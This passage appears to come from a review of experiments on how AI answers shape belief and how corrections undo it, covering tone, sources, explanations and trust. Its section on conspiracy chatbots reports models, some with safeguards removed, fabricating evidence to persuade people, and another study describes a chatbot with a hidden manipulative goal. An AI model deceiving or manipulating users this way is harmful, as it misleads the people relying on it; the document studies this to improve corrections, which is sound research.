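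That rule let the researchers distinguish a shift towards the AI's position from a belief switch, which occurs whenever someone crosses the midpoint. For example, if the AI argues for a claim, someone who goes from 45 to 55 has shifted by 10 and switched, while someone who goes from 55 to 95 has shifted by 40 without switching.

| Tone of the answer | Average shift towards the AI | Switching compared with hedged answers |
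|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 | – |
| Medium | 15.6 | More likely |
| Assertive | 13.2 | No reliable difference |

Answers of medium confidence shifted people's convictions the most and were the most likely to make them switch sides. More detail also increased both effects, and roughly doubled the odds of switching. Detailed answers of medium confidence were therefore the most persuasive, though Wu and colleagues found no sign that combining the two had an extra effect. Assertive answers shifted convictions more than hedged ones but were not reliably better at getting people to switch sides. The researchers suspect that overconfidence makes an answer less persuasive. By contrast, the city-guessing experiment used numerical confidence scores, and people followed the AI more often when its stated confidence was higher.

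In 21% of cases people switched to the AI's side, in 29% they already agreed and became surer, and in 9% they disagreed and became less sure. Counting only the switches would miss the last two groups. In another 19% of cases people moved away from the AI's position. Some of them had misread it, since people misidentified the AI's side in about one case in ten. The share moving away falls to 12% when measured against the position people thought the AI had taken.

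The choice of measure would matter even more after a correction. For the resident whose belief in chlorine went from 40 to 75 and back to 47, counting only switches would make the correction look complete, although the belief is still 7 points above where it started.

In this experiment, people moved further on factual claims (15.4 points on average) than on opinions (10.9). This is mostly good news, because the AI was always right on the factual claims. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether detail and a neutral tone make people more likely to follow a wrong answer.

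### Sources and contradictions

Some features of an answer may help readers judge it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta got half of them wrong. Its answers appeared alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both.

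The middle columns of the table give the percentage of participants who answered correctly. The last two columns combine these percentages for an assistant that is right half the time, as Theta was, and for one that is right 90% of the time. The last column assumes that people would treat a more accurate assistant's answers the same way they treated Theta's.

| Given with the answer | Theta right | Theta wrong | Overall, AI right 50% | Overall, AI right 90% |
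|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 21.8 | 44.5 | 62.7 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 | 47.7 | 72.1 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 31.8 | 52.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | 79.9 | 23.1 | 51.5 | 74.2 |

Explanations made people follow Theta more whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them follow right answers more and wrong answers less. On these figures, sources alone work better than explanations alone if the assistant is right less than about 75% of the time, and explanations work better above that. Explanations increase overreliance, but with a very accurate assistant, the benefit of people accepting more right answers can outweigh that harm.

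Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% of those who had sources but did not open them. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. These sources were also real and mostly accurate, whereas in Li and Aral's experiment, invented references raised trust as much as real ones.

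When Theta was wrong, even good sources raised people's confidence in their final answers, from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Explanations also raised confidence, and they discouraged follow-up questions. After a wrong answer with no sources or explanation, 65% of participants wanted to ask one, compared with 28% after a wrong answer with an explanation. Follow-up questions are one of the few ways an ordinary user might discover a mistake, so explanations may make errors both more persuasive and less likely to be corrected.

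People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions. In one explanation, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million out of about 430 million, which is about half. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so something else about those questions could account for part of the difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that interfaces could highlight such inconsistencies. A better model would probably contradict itself less often, giving readers fewer of these clues.

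### Arguments for both sides

An assistant could also argue both for and against a claim. Chenglei Si and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, in which 80 people checked factual claims. People who read an AI's explanation were about as accurate as those who used search results, and faster, but they relied too much on the explanation when it was wrong. Showing people explanations for both sides reduced this overreliance but didn't make them significantly more accurate than search results did. Kim and colleagues point out that the study had only 16 people in each condition.

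Presenting arguments for both sides resembles the counterexplanations that reduced perseverance among the firefighter students, except that the assistant writes the opposing case. However, one of the two arguments always supports a falsehood, and Danry and colleagues found that even GPT-3 could write false arguments that shifted people's beliefs. If the assistant knows that one side is much more likely, giving both sides equal space also hides the most useful thing it could tell the reader. A calibrated probability next to the two arguments would restore that information, though readers might then follow the number and skip the arguments.

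Two-sided answers look more promising for correction because, like Leung and Urminsky's broad answers, they leave the reader with an alternative. To test this, researchers would need to withdraw one of the two arguments and check whether less of its influence on readers' beliefs remains than after withdrawing a one-sided answer.

### When checking is cheap

Explanations do sometimes reduce overreliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which a total of 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. People relied less on the AI's wrong answers when the explanation was easier to use or when a right answer earned them more money. The researchers propose that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain, so they accept the answer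 without checking if the explanation takes as much work to verify as the task itself.

This account fits much of the other evidence. Readers can't work out by thinking alone whether an award honoured HIV research or whether a particular student passed a course, so explanations in those tasks gave them something to believe but no easy way to test it. With Theta's claim about Brazil, they could test the explanation by comparing two numbers in the same paragraph. Sources fall in between, since checking them takes a click and some reading, and most of Kim and colleagues' participants didn't do it.

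An explanation of the odd-tasting water could also be easy or hard to check. If the assistant links to the plant's log, a resident can check in seconds whether the plant raised its chlorine dose on Tuesday, but most residents can't test the general claim about how chlorine reacts with plant matter. Residents may also find it easier to give up the claim about Tuesday's dose after a correction, as the firefighter experiments suggested.

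## Chatbots that argue for a conspiracy theory, and the correction afterwards

In the experiments on verdicts and explanations, researchers measured how readily people adopted an AI's answer but did not then correct it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) added a correction in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Their chatbots argued for conspiracy theories, and another chatbot then rebutted the arguments. Participants rated their belief before the arguments, after them, and again after the rebuttal.

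### Arguing for and against

Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and wrote why they half believed and half doubted it. An AI system condensed this into one sentence, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only those who rated it between 25 and 75 continued. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

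Participants then talked with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory. They sent four or five messages on average, about 120 words in all, while the chatbot wrote 800 to 2,600 words, depending on the study. Except in Study 3, its instructions also allowed it to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief.

| Study | Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
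|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4 | Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two studies, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was about as good at promoting a theory as at discrediting it. Its ordinary safeguards made no difference, since the standard version argued for the conspiracy in 97% of conversations. The fourth model in Study 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory whatever its instructions, so belief fell by 14 points even among people whose chatbot was supposed to promote it. All four developers have since released stronger models, so these numbers are a poor guide to how persuasive or compliant current assistants are.

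The averages don't show that belief changes were distributed differently depending on which side the chatbot argued. In Study 1, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. False arguments slightly increased many people's belief, while true arguments led a smaller number to abandon the theory almost entirely.

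### An admission and a rebuttal

The correction began with a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, which participants confirmed they understood. They then had a second conversation, with a fresh copy of GPT-4o that had the full transcript of the first one and the instructions behind it. Its task was to find and rebut each false claim. In the terms used for the tap water, the notice was a retraction and the second conversation was a refutation.

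One participant in Study 2 initially rated the claim that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour at 49. After GPT-4o argued for the claim with fabricated evidence, the rating rose to 99. It fell to 10 after a second conversation, which included the explanation that the trails are contrails.

Most people moved much less than that, but the average followed the same course.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
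|---|---|---|
| Shift after the chatbot argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| Change after the correction | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| Final belief compared with the start | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| Reversal share | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The rows don't add up exactly because the researchers adjusted the first one for differences in starting belief. A reversal share of 1.4 means that the correction lowered belief by 40% more than the chatbot had raised it. No other experiment described so far had a reversal share this high. In the warehouse experiment, for example, the bare retraction removed 8% of the false theory's influence.

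In Study 4, unlike the first three, everyone received the corrective conversation, including people whose chatbot had argued against the theory and might also have invented evidence. Costello and colleagues report that the correction again reversed the effect of arguments for a conspiracy but preserved the effect of arguments against one. It seems that the corrections did more than push people back to where they had started, and that people could give up some bad evidence for a true conclusion and still believe it.

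### Below the start is not the same as no residue

The false arguments may still have had some effect after the correction, even though belief ended below its starting point. The rebuttals, such as the water plant's dosing records, were also evidence against the claim itself, and would have lowered the belief of someone who had never talked to the first chatbot. Measuring any remaining effect would require a group that had only the second conversation, which Costello and colleagues did not include.

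The closest available comparison is with participants whose only conversation was with a chatbot that argued against the theory. In Study 1, their belief ended 12.1 points below where it started, compared with 5.8 points below for people who heard the false arguments and then the correction, a gap of 6.3 points. In Study 2, the gap was 9.7 points (12.9 minus 3.2). If the corrective conversation argued against the theory as strongly as the ordinary one, roughly half of the false arguments' effect remained after the correction in Study 1, and about four-fifths in Study 2.

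These figures are rough and could easily be too high. The corrective chatbot had to rebut particular claims, whereas the ordinary one could respond to any reasons the participant had given and could make things up. If the rebuttals made a weaker case, the true residue is smaller than estimated. The admission could bias the estimate in the other direction, because someone who has just learned that an AI fabricated its case may reasonably think less of the theory itself.

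Many participants could also have ended above their starting belief even though the average ended below it. For example, if 16% of participants ended 45 points below their starting belief (both figures are invented, though the chemtrails participant fell by nearly that much), the other 84% would have to end about 1.7 points above theirs on average for the overall average to be 5.8 points below. This could have happened, since refutations in this experiment tended to produce a few very large changes, so it would be useful to report the share of people who ended above their own starting point.

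Another reading is that the correction was a new act of persuasion, about as strong as an AI's case against a conspiracy theory usually is. It lowered average belief in Study 1 from about 69 to 49, a fall of 28%. As described below, similar conversations lowered the beliefs of committed conspiracy believers by about 20%. The reversal share is above 1 partly because the original shift was modest. If the first chatbot had moved people by 40 points, a 19-point correction would have left about half of that shift in place.

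### Why stories about companies were harder to undo

Musolff and colleagues found that about a quarter of a false story's effect remained after a retraction. This looks inconsistent with a reversal share of 1.4, but the two experiments corrected people in different ways. Participants in the company task learned only that the analyst had meant another company, not that the praise was undeserved, so any remaining influence was measured as distance from 50.

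A residue of the same proportion would not be visible in the conspiracy experiment, because people would still finish below their starting belief. A quarter of the 13.6-point shift in Study 1 is about 3 points. If the counterevidence alone lowered belief by 12 points, as in the ordinary conversations against the theory, people with that residue would have finished about 9 points below where they started. They finished 5.8 points below, so the experiment gives no reason to think that a conversation with a chatbot leaves a smaller residue than a paragraph about a company.

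Two other studies suggest that refutations work because of the evidence they contain. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested eight variations of their debunking conversations with 1,297 people. The effect persisted in most of them, but according to a summary by Rani, Danry and colleagues in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2026), it disappeared when the AI had to persuade without presenting counterevidence. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Hopkins, Costello and colleagues studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Talking with an AI that checked their particular claim reduced their confidence in it more than a simple statement that it was wrong, which is close to a bare retraction. Tailoring the AI's arguments to the person's values as well made no significant difference.

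Neither study shows how much of the correction in the 2026 experiments came from the admission and how much from the refutation, because participants didn't rate their belief between reading the notice and starting the second conversation.

### How far the result reaches

The conditions favoured correction. It came within minutes, before people had acted on the false belief or discussed it with anyone else. Every participant received it, the consent form had already mentioned that some information might be inaccurate, and the corrective chatbot had exact information about what the first one had claimed and why. An assistant that gave a wrong answer days earlier has none of these advantages unless it keeps the conversation and someone notices the error. The corrective chatbot was also a capable persuader. In Studies 1 and 2 it was much the same model as the one that had misled people, so the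 two were evenly matched. Study 4 is more encouraging, since GPT-4o also reversed the influence of newer models that had moved beliefs further than GPT-4o had in the earlier studies.

Participants had also chosen theories they were unsure about, which excluded people with a settled view or an identity tied to it. The experiments tested only conversations, so they can't show whether a false verdict, probability or ranked list would have been easier or harder to correct with the same rebuttal.

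The correction may also have changed people's ratings more than their beliefs. They gave the final rating just after confirming that an AI had probably misled them, and some may have wanted to show that they were no longer fooled. However, Costello and colleagues point to evidence that participants in online experiments seldom change their answers to suit the researchers. A stricter test would ask what people infer about related events, as in the warehouse experiment, where few students blamed the paint when asked directly but most still mentioned it in other answers.

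The correction was also limited because the corrective chatbot was instructed to rebut false claims, and an argument can mislead without containing any. In Study 3, where the chatbot arguing for a theory had to be accurate, only 5.9% of its claims in favour of the theory were clearly false, down from 22.8% in Study 2, yet belief still rose by 4.6 points. In Studies 1 and 2, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points. Psychologists use the term paltering for creating a false impression with true statements. An assistant could, for example, accurately list several odd coincidences around an event and leave out the ordinary explanation for each. Correcting that requires adding the missing context, because there is no false claim to retract.

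When GPT-4o was required to be accurate, however, belief rose about two-thirds less than in the first two studies, partly because it refused to argue for the theory, or ended up arguing against it, in about 15% of conversations. Its arguments against conspiracy theories were about as effective as before. Preventing a false answer in this way also removes the need to correct it, so there is no concern about what effect remains after a correction.

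People were more reluctant to share what the chatbots had argued than to believe it. In Study 4, participants drafted a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude, Grok or Gemini argued for it, the share rose by 9 points or less, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Participants didn't draft another post after the correction, so the study didn't measure whether the correction changed what they would share.

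### Two months later

The 2026 experiments ended with the correction, so they don't show how long the false belief or its reversal lasts. The best evidence on duration comes from an earlier paper that tested only refutation, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Its participants already believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it, then spent about eight minutes discussing it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to talk them out of it. A control group discussed an unrelated subject with the same model.

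In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and in the second, 12.3 points more. Each is a reduction of about a fifth. The researchers contacted people from the first experiment after ten days and again after two months, and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. If the 14% who didn't respond are assumed to have returned to their original belief, the effect is still 12.7 points.

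The effect was smaller for people who considered the theory important to their view of the world, at about 6 points for those who gave it the highest importance rating. It was larger for people who trusted AI more. The conversations also lowered belief in conspiracy theories they did not cover, by about 3 points on average.

In 2026 *Science*, which had published this paper, issued an expression of concern about it after the researchers learned of inconsistencies in their public dataset, investigated them and reported errors to the journal. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, they had applied the criteria for excluding participants inconsistently, and a coding mistake had added extra rows to the dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 people in the main analyses. In their summary, they still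 report a reduction in belief of about 20% that lasted two months, but the exact figures above come from the original version. Political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two experiments of their own, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, also found reductions with another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

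It is unusual for an effect to last two months without fading. The standalone corrections described earlier lost most of their influence after a delay. The AI's effect may have lasted because it answered the particular evidence each person had offered, instead of only telling them the belief was false. Someone who has forgotten the conversation may still find their old reasons unconvincing. This is a guess, since none of these studies compared a tailored conversation with a generic correction over the same two months.

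False beliefs from a chatbot may not last as long as true ones. An AI's arguments for and against a theory had similar immediate effects, but outside the laboratory people will probably run into evidence against a new false belief and support for a new true one. Testing this would mean leaving people misled for weeks, which Costello and colleagues avoided by correcting every participant immediately. A safer design could use harmless invented claims, such as the number of good reviews a fictional product received.

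Refuting one false belief may not help people recognize the next one. Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for a month. Participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fabricated, discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone. Accuracy rose by 21% with the AI's help, but by the fourth week people's unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start. The decline is weak evidence that the conversations eroded people's skills, because the study was small and used different news items in each session. It does count against the hope that the conversations would teach people to spot falsehoods on their own.

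### An article or a conversation

A conversation usually contains more words than a written answer, and its content depends on the person's questions and doubts. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tried to hold the content constant. They had GPT-4o write short articles rebutting rumours about voter fraud or inaccurate voter rolls, and built a chatbot that presented the same arguments and facts step by step and answered questions about them. They ran the experiment with 5,432 registered American voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election.

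Some participants read the article, others talked with the chatbot, and a control group received AI-written material on unrelated voting topics in one of those two forms. Everyone then read two published news articles containing the rumours and rated their agreement with them from 0 to 10. Because the rebuttal came before the falsehood, which psychologists call prebunking, the experiment doesn't show how well either form would work as a correction.

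| | Immediately after reading the rumours | After the election, a week or more later |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on agreement with the rebutted rumours | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Effect on agreement with rumours on the other topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |

The effects were small but lasted in part. About 63% of the effect on the rebutted rumours remained at the second interview, though the true figure could be anywhere from a small fraction to all of it. The effect on the topic that participants had not discussed faded less, which suggests that the material made people warier of election rumours in general. Confidence in the national election also rose at first, but no reliable gain remained after the vote. By then, the result itself had changed Republicans' and Democrats' confidence in the count far more than the material had.

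Linegar and colleagues predicted that the chatbot would reduce belief in the rumours more than the article, but found that the two performed comparably. That would make the far cheaper article the sensible choice. However, they assigned only 624 people, about one in ten, to the article condition. Scaling the published standard error to a group of that size gives a margin of about 0.3 points on either side, as large as the average effect. It would therefore be hard to distinguish an article that worked as well as the chatbot from one that did nothing or worked twice as well.

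About 31% of the people assigned to the chatbot sent fewer than three messages, so the comparison measures the effect of offering people a conversation in a survey, whether or not they have one. Among participants who engaged with whichever form they received, the immediate effect on the rumours was 0.46 points, up from 0.32. Conversations like those in the conspiracy experiments, where people had picked a theory that already interested them, may therefore have worked partly because the participants wanted to talk.

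## What happens after an assistant is shown to be wrong

Someone who learns that an assistant was wrong can give up the belief, trust the assistant less, or both. For example, the resident with the odd-tasting water may stop blaming chlorine but keep asking the same assistant about everything else, or may delete the app but still half believe that chlorine was the cause. Several research teams have studied one of these changes, and a few have studied both.

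### Who delivers the correction

Sen and Lee (2026, *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*) measured belief in a chatbot's false claim and trust in the chatbot. Participants spent about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and favourite food. During a conversation about health, Drew made a false claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants rated their belief in the claim, chatted some more, and then received a correction from Drew, an expert chatbot named Dr. Kerry, or a web page. All ratings used seven-point scales.

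| | Drew corrected itself | Expert chatbot | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.61 |
| Drew's trustworthiness afterwards | 5.59 | 4.79 | 4.76 |
| Drew's expertise afterwards | 5.52 | 4.72 | 4.78 |

Sen and Lee conclude that the three corrections worked equally well, but their data can't establish that. The analysis covers only 102 people, or about 34 per group, and the changes in belief varied a lot from person to person. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the expert and the web page runs from roughly −0.4 to 1.2 points, so the expert may have lowered belief by about 0.4 points less than the web page or by as much as 1.2 points more, which is over 40% of the average fall. A non-significant result means only that the study didn't detect a difference. To show that two corrections are equivalent, researchers would have to decide how small a difference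 is negligible, then recruit enough people for the whole interval to fall within that margin. With a margin of half a point, they would need over 200 people in each group.

The experiment also measured only one of the three quantities, the fall in belief. Participants first rated the claim after Drew had made it, and every group received Drew's claim. Sen and Lee took the false claims from common health misconceptions, so some participants probably believed them already. The shift that Drew caused and the residue are therefore unknown.

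Participants who heard Drew correct itself trusted it about 0.8 points more than the other groups did, a difference large enough to stand out even in groups this small. But participants rated Drew only once, at the end, and every group received a correction, so the experiment can't show whether Drew kept its original credibility by correcting itself, lost less of it than in the other groups, or gained some. In their comments, people who had heard Drew correct itself described it as honest or able to learn. In the other groups, some people felt deceived, and one suspected that Drew had been friendly to cover up a lie.

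The extra trust may not be deserved. Drew corrected itself because the researchers had scripted it to, and a real assistant that catches one of its errors may miss others. A company could reasonably conclude from the result that its assistant should announce its own mistakes. Users would benefit from that, but less so if the announcements made them check the assistant's other answers less often.

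### Warning readers or rebutting the article

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite pattern, in which people lost trust in a source but still believed what it had told them. In two experiments with 1,223 American participants, most people read a misleading article by ChatGPT that argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich eventually benefit everyone. A control group read neutral text. Participants then rated how much they agreed with seven statements related to the theory and how much they trusted AI-generated information.

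Some participants first read a warning that AI systems reflect human biases and sometimes invent facts. In both experiments, the warning lowered trust in AI-generated information but did not reliably reduce the article's influence. ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it can make mistakes changed neither trust nor the article's influence. In the second experiment, some participants read a 77-word rebuttal after the article, with a summary of the criticisms of the theory and a statement that fact-checkers had found the arguments misleading.

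The published statistics are enough to estimate how much of the article's influence remained in that experiment. When groups are the same size, the gap between two averages is proportional to the square root of its F value, the test statistic for a difference between groups.

| Second experiment | Share of the article's effect that remained |
|---|---|
| Warning before the article | 70% |
| Rebuttal after the article | 57% |
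| Both | 24% |

In the first experiment, about 89% of the article's effect remained after the warning. The rebuttal's advantage over the warning is smaller than the researchers' headline suggests, since the two did not differ significantly. Spearing and colleagues also write that combining the warning and rebuttal eliminated the article's influence entirely. About a quarter of the effect remained after both, which could be due to chance, but the data are compatible with anything from none of the effect remaining to about half. More of the effect may remain after a rebuttal than these figures show, because the rebuttal criticised the theory itself and the control group never read those criticisms.

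The warning may have done so little partly because the article's influence never depended much on who had written it. Participants were about equally persuaded whether the byline named ChatGPT or a person called Alex Kennedy. A reader who accepts a claim because of the argument still has the argument after losing trust in the author, much as the firefighter students kept their reasons after the case studies had been discredited. Participants were warned that AI can invent studies and experts, but they weren't told, and few could have guessed, that the article's Professor Michael Roberts, whose research supposedly linked tax incentives to a 30% rise in innovation and patents, did not exist.

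A more specific warning seems to work better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful objective. For some of them, the interface flagged manipulative messages during the conversation, named the tactic and explained what the chatbot might be trying to achieve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people who saw no flags. The flags limited belief change as it happened, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same information would undo a belief afterwards. It also doesn't show whether such flags would make people reject good advice, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot.

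### Four wrong answers in a row

Even if distrust doesn't undo the effect of an assistant's last answer, it might protect people from the next one. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with questions that have two possible answers, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. Students answered 30 questions, then discussed five of them with an "advisor", OpenAI's GPT-4.5 instructed to argue for an assigned answer. On the first four questions, the advisor was either always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

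The screen showed the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment (123 students) but not in the second (128 students). The table shows the share of students who adopted the assistant's answer on the fifth question.

| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Correct answers shown | Correct answers not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
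| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Students who saw the correct answers noticed the errors. They rated the assistant that was always wrong 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and the one that was always right 4.1, and they accurately judged that the first had said many more incorrect things. Most of them still changed their answer to match the wrong assistant's advice.

The fifth question was the one each student felt least sure about. Jones and colleagues calculate that about 40% would have switched by chance alone, compared with the 61% who did. The four exposed errors therefore removed much, but not all, of the assistant's influence.

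Whether the rest was a mistake depends on what students believed beforehand. Suppose a student expects the assistant to be right 80% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it get four answers right and one wrong. Four more errors bring the tally to four right out of nine, or 44%, and the student should stop following its advice. Another student may hold the same view as firmly as if they had seen 40 right answers and 10 wrong. Four errors lower this student's estimate only to 74%, so if they are 60% sure of their own answer, they should still switch to the assistant's. People who have used chatbots for years may resemble the second student.

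That defence doesn't apply to the second experiment, where students rejected some false claims but didn't come to distrust the assistant that made them. When an assistant disagreed with students on one of the first four questions, it persuaded them 83% of the time if it was the one that was always right, and 53% of the time if it was the one that was always wrong. So students could often tell a bad argument from a good one, at least on questions where they had felt sure of their answer. But by the fifth question, the two assistants were about equally persuasive.

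In a further experiment, Jones and colleagues compared an assistant running on GPT-5 with human advisers, and showed people the correct answers. After a perfect record, the AI persuaded 90% of people and the human advisers 51%. After two right answers and two wrong ones, the AI persuaded 55% and the humans 45%. The AI was already much more persuasive on the first question, before either had a record. Trust in an assistant seems to start high and fall when people see its errors.

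The screen corrected each wrong answer as soon as the student had responded, but the researchers didn't ask about the same question again. Their results show how an exposed error affects trust in the next answer, but not how much students still believed the first one.

### After the assistant is switched off

People can also keep making an AI assistant's errors after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether an image of a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. An AI system labelled each sample "positive" or "negative" without giving reasons. It was right about most samples but always wrong about those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, which people working alone rarely misjudged.

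In two of the experiments, the researchers later switched the AI off and let people continue alone. In a follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute also warned some participants beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives the error rate on the samples that the AI always mislabelled.

| Experiment | With the AI | After the AI was switched off | People who had not used the AI |
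|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5–6% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, third experiment, no warning | 35% | 24% | 4–6% |
| 2026, third experiment, warning | 32% | 15% | 4–6% |

In the second 2023 experiment, a little under half of the extra errors remained after the AI was removed, and in the third, almost all remained. People also extended the AI's mistake to samples it had never labelled, which had equal numbers of dark and light cells. Those who had worked with the AI put 58% of these samples in the category its error favoured, compared with 43% for those who hadn't.

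In those two experiments, 58% and 81% of the participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice. Nobody told them which labels had been wrong, so the experiments tested the effect of removing the assistant, not of correcting its answers. Vicente and Matute suggest that people either had trouble returning to careful inspection or had learned a new rule from the labels. The second possibility would explain why the errors spread to new samples. It would also mean that answers can affect later judgments without a story or explanation, if people receive the same kind of verdict often enough.

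The warnings had mixed results. In the first experiment of 2026, telling people that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong reduced errors while the AI was on, from 29% to 13%. Telling them that 80% were correct, which is the same fact, lowered errors only to 20%, which was not a statistically reliable change. In the second experiment, a general warning lowered errors from about 30% to 17% with the AI and from about 28% to 14% after it was removed. In the third, the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was on.

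In the third experiment, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other once they worked alone, so the gap between 15% and 24% could be due to chance. Vicente and Matute nevertheless conclude that the warning protected people, because only the unwarned group still differed significantly from people who had never used the AI.

These warnings still worked better overall than the one Spearing and colleagues gave their readers. Participants in the tissue task could check a suspicious label against the sample next to it on the screen, while readers of an article about economics had no such way to check it.

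*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found that people's own judgments can drift while they work with a biased AI. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and decided whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were more sad than happy. An earlier group had called 53% of the sets sad, and an AI model trained on that group's answers called 65% of them sad. The model exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When trained on random labels, 53% of them sad, it called every set sad.

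New participants first judged 150 sets alone and called 49.9% of them sad. They then judged 300 more, each time giving their own answer before seeing the AI's. The share they called sad rose from 50.7% in the first block of these trials to 61.4% in the last. People who saw other humans' answers showed no such rise.

The drift appeared in answers that people gave before they saw the AI's judgment of the same faces, so following the AI's advice can't explain it. It built up over hundreds of the AI's answers, each with little effect, so retracting any one of them would probably do little to reverse it. Glickman and Sharot did not test whether telling this group that the AI was biased would be enough to remove the drift.

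### A conversation or a bare hint

Only two of these teams varied the form of the wrong answer. Among the others, Sen and Lee varied who corrected it, Spearing and colleagues varied the byline and what readers learned about the article, and the AI in the tissue experiments always gave only labels.

Jones and colleagues' third experiment, with 420 students, compared the effects of a conversation and a hint. The hint was a single line that named one answer as correct without giving reasons. This time, each student's last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of students it persuaded.

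| Assistant's record | Conversation, correct answers shown | Conversation, not shown | Hint, correct answers shown | Hint, not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right before | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong before | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Overall, conversations led 42% of students to abandon a correct answer they were almost certain of, compared with 17% for hints. Seeing the assistant's errors reduced its influence by a similar proportion in both forms, from 48% to 21% for conversations and from 16% to 6% for hints. Conversations kept more influence because they started with more. This is also part of the reason the false stories about companies had a larger remaining effect than bare recommendations. But with only about 50 students in each group, neither the 21% nor the 6% was reliably above chance.

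Conversation also helped students distinguish true answers from false ones. On the earlier questions, among students who didn't see the correct answers, the assistant persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. With hints, it persuaded fewer students when it was right (25%) than when it was wrong (32%). Arguments gave students something to evaluate, but this helped mainly when people already felt sure. Pooling their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI arguing for the truth was about 17 percentage points more persuasive than one arguing for a falsehood when people were 90% confident in their own answer, but only about 1 point more persuasive when they were 50% confident. People presumably consult assistants mostly when their confidence is low.

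In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant, and varied how conversational the chatbot was. Each person sent it one question and received a reply containing false information, in one case that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, according to a Penn State University news report, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). They were also less inclined to think of a more conversational chatbot as a machine that lacks intuition and judgment, a belief that might otherwise have made them more sceptical.

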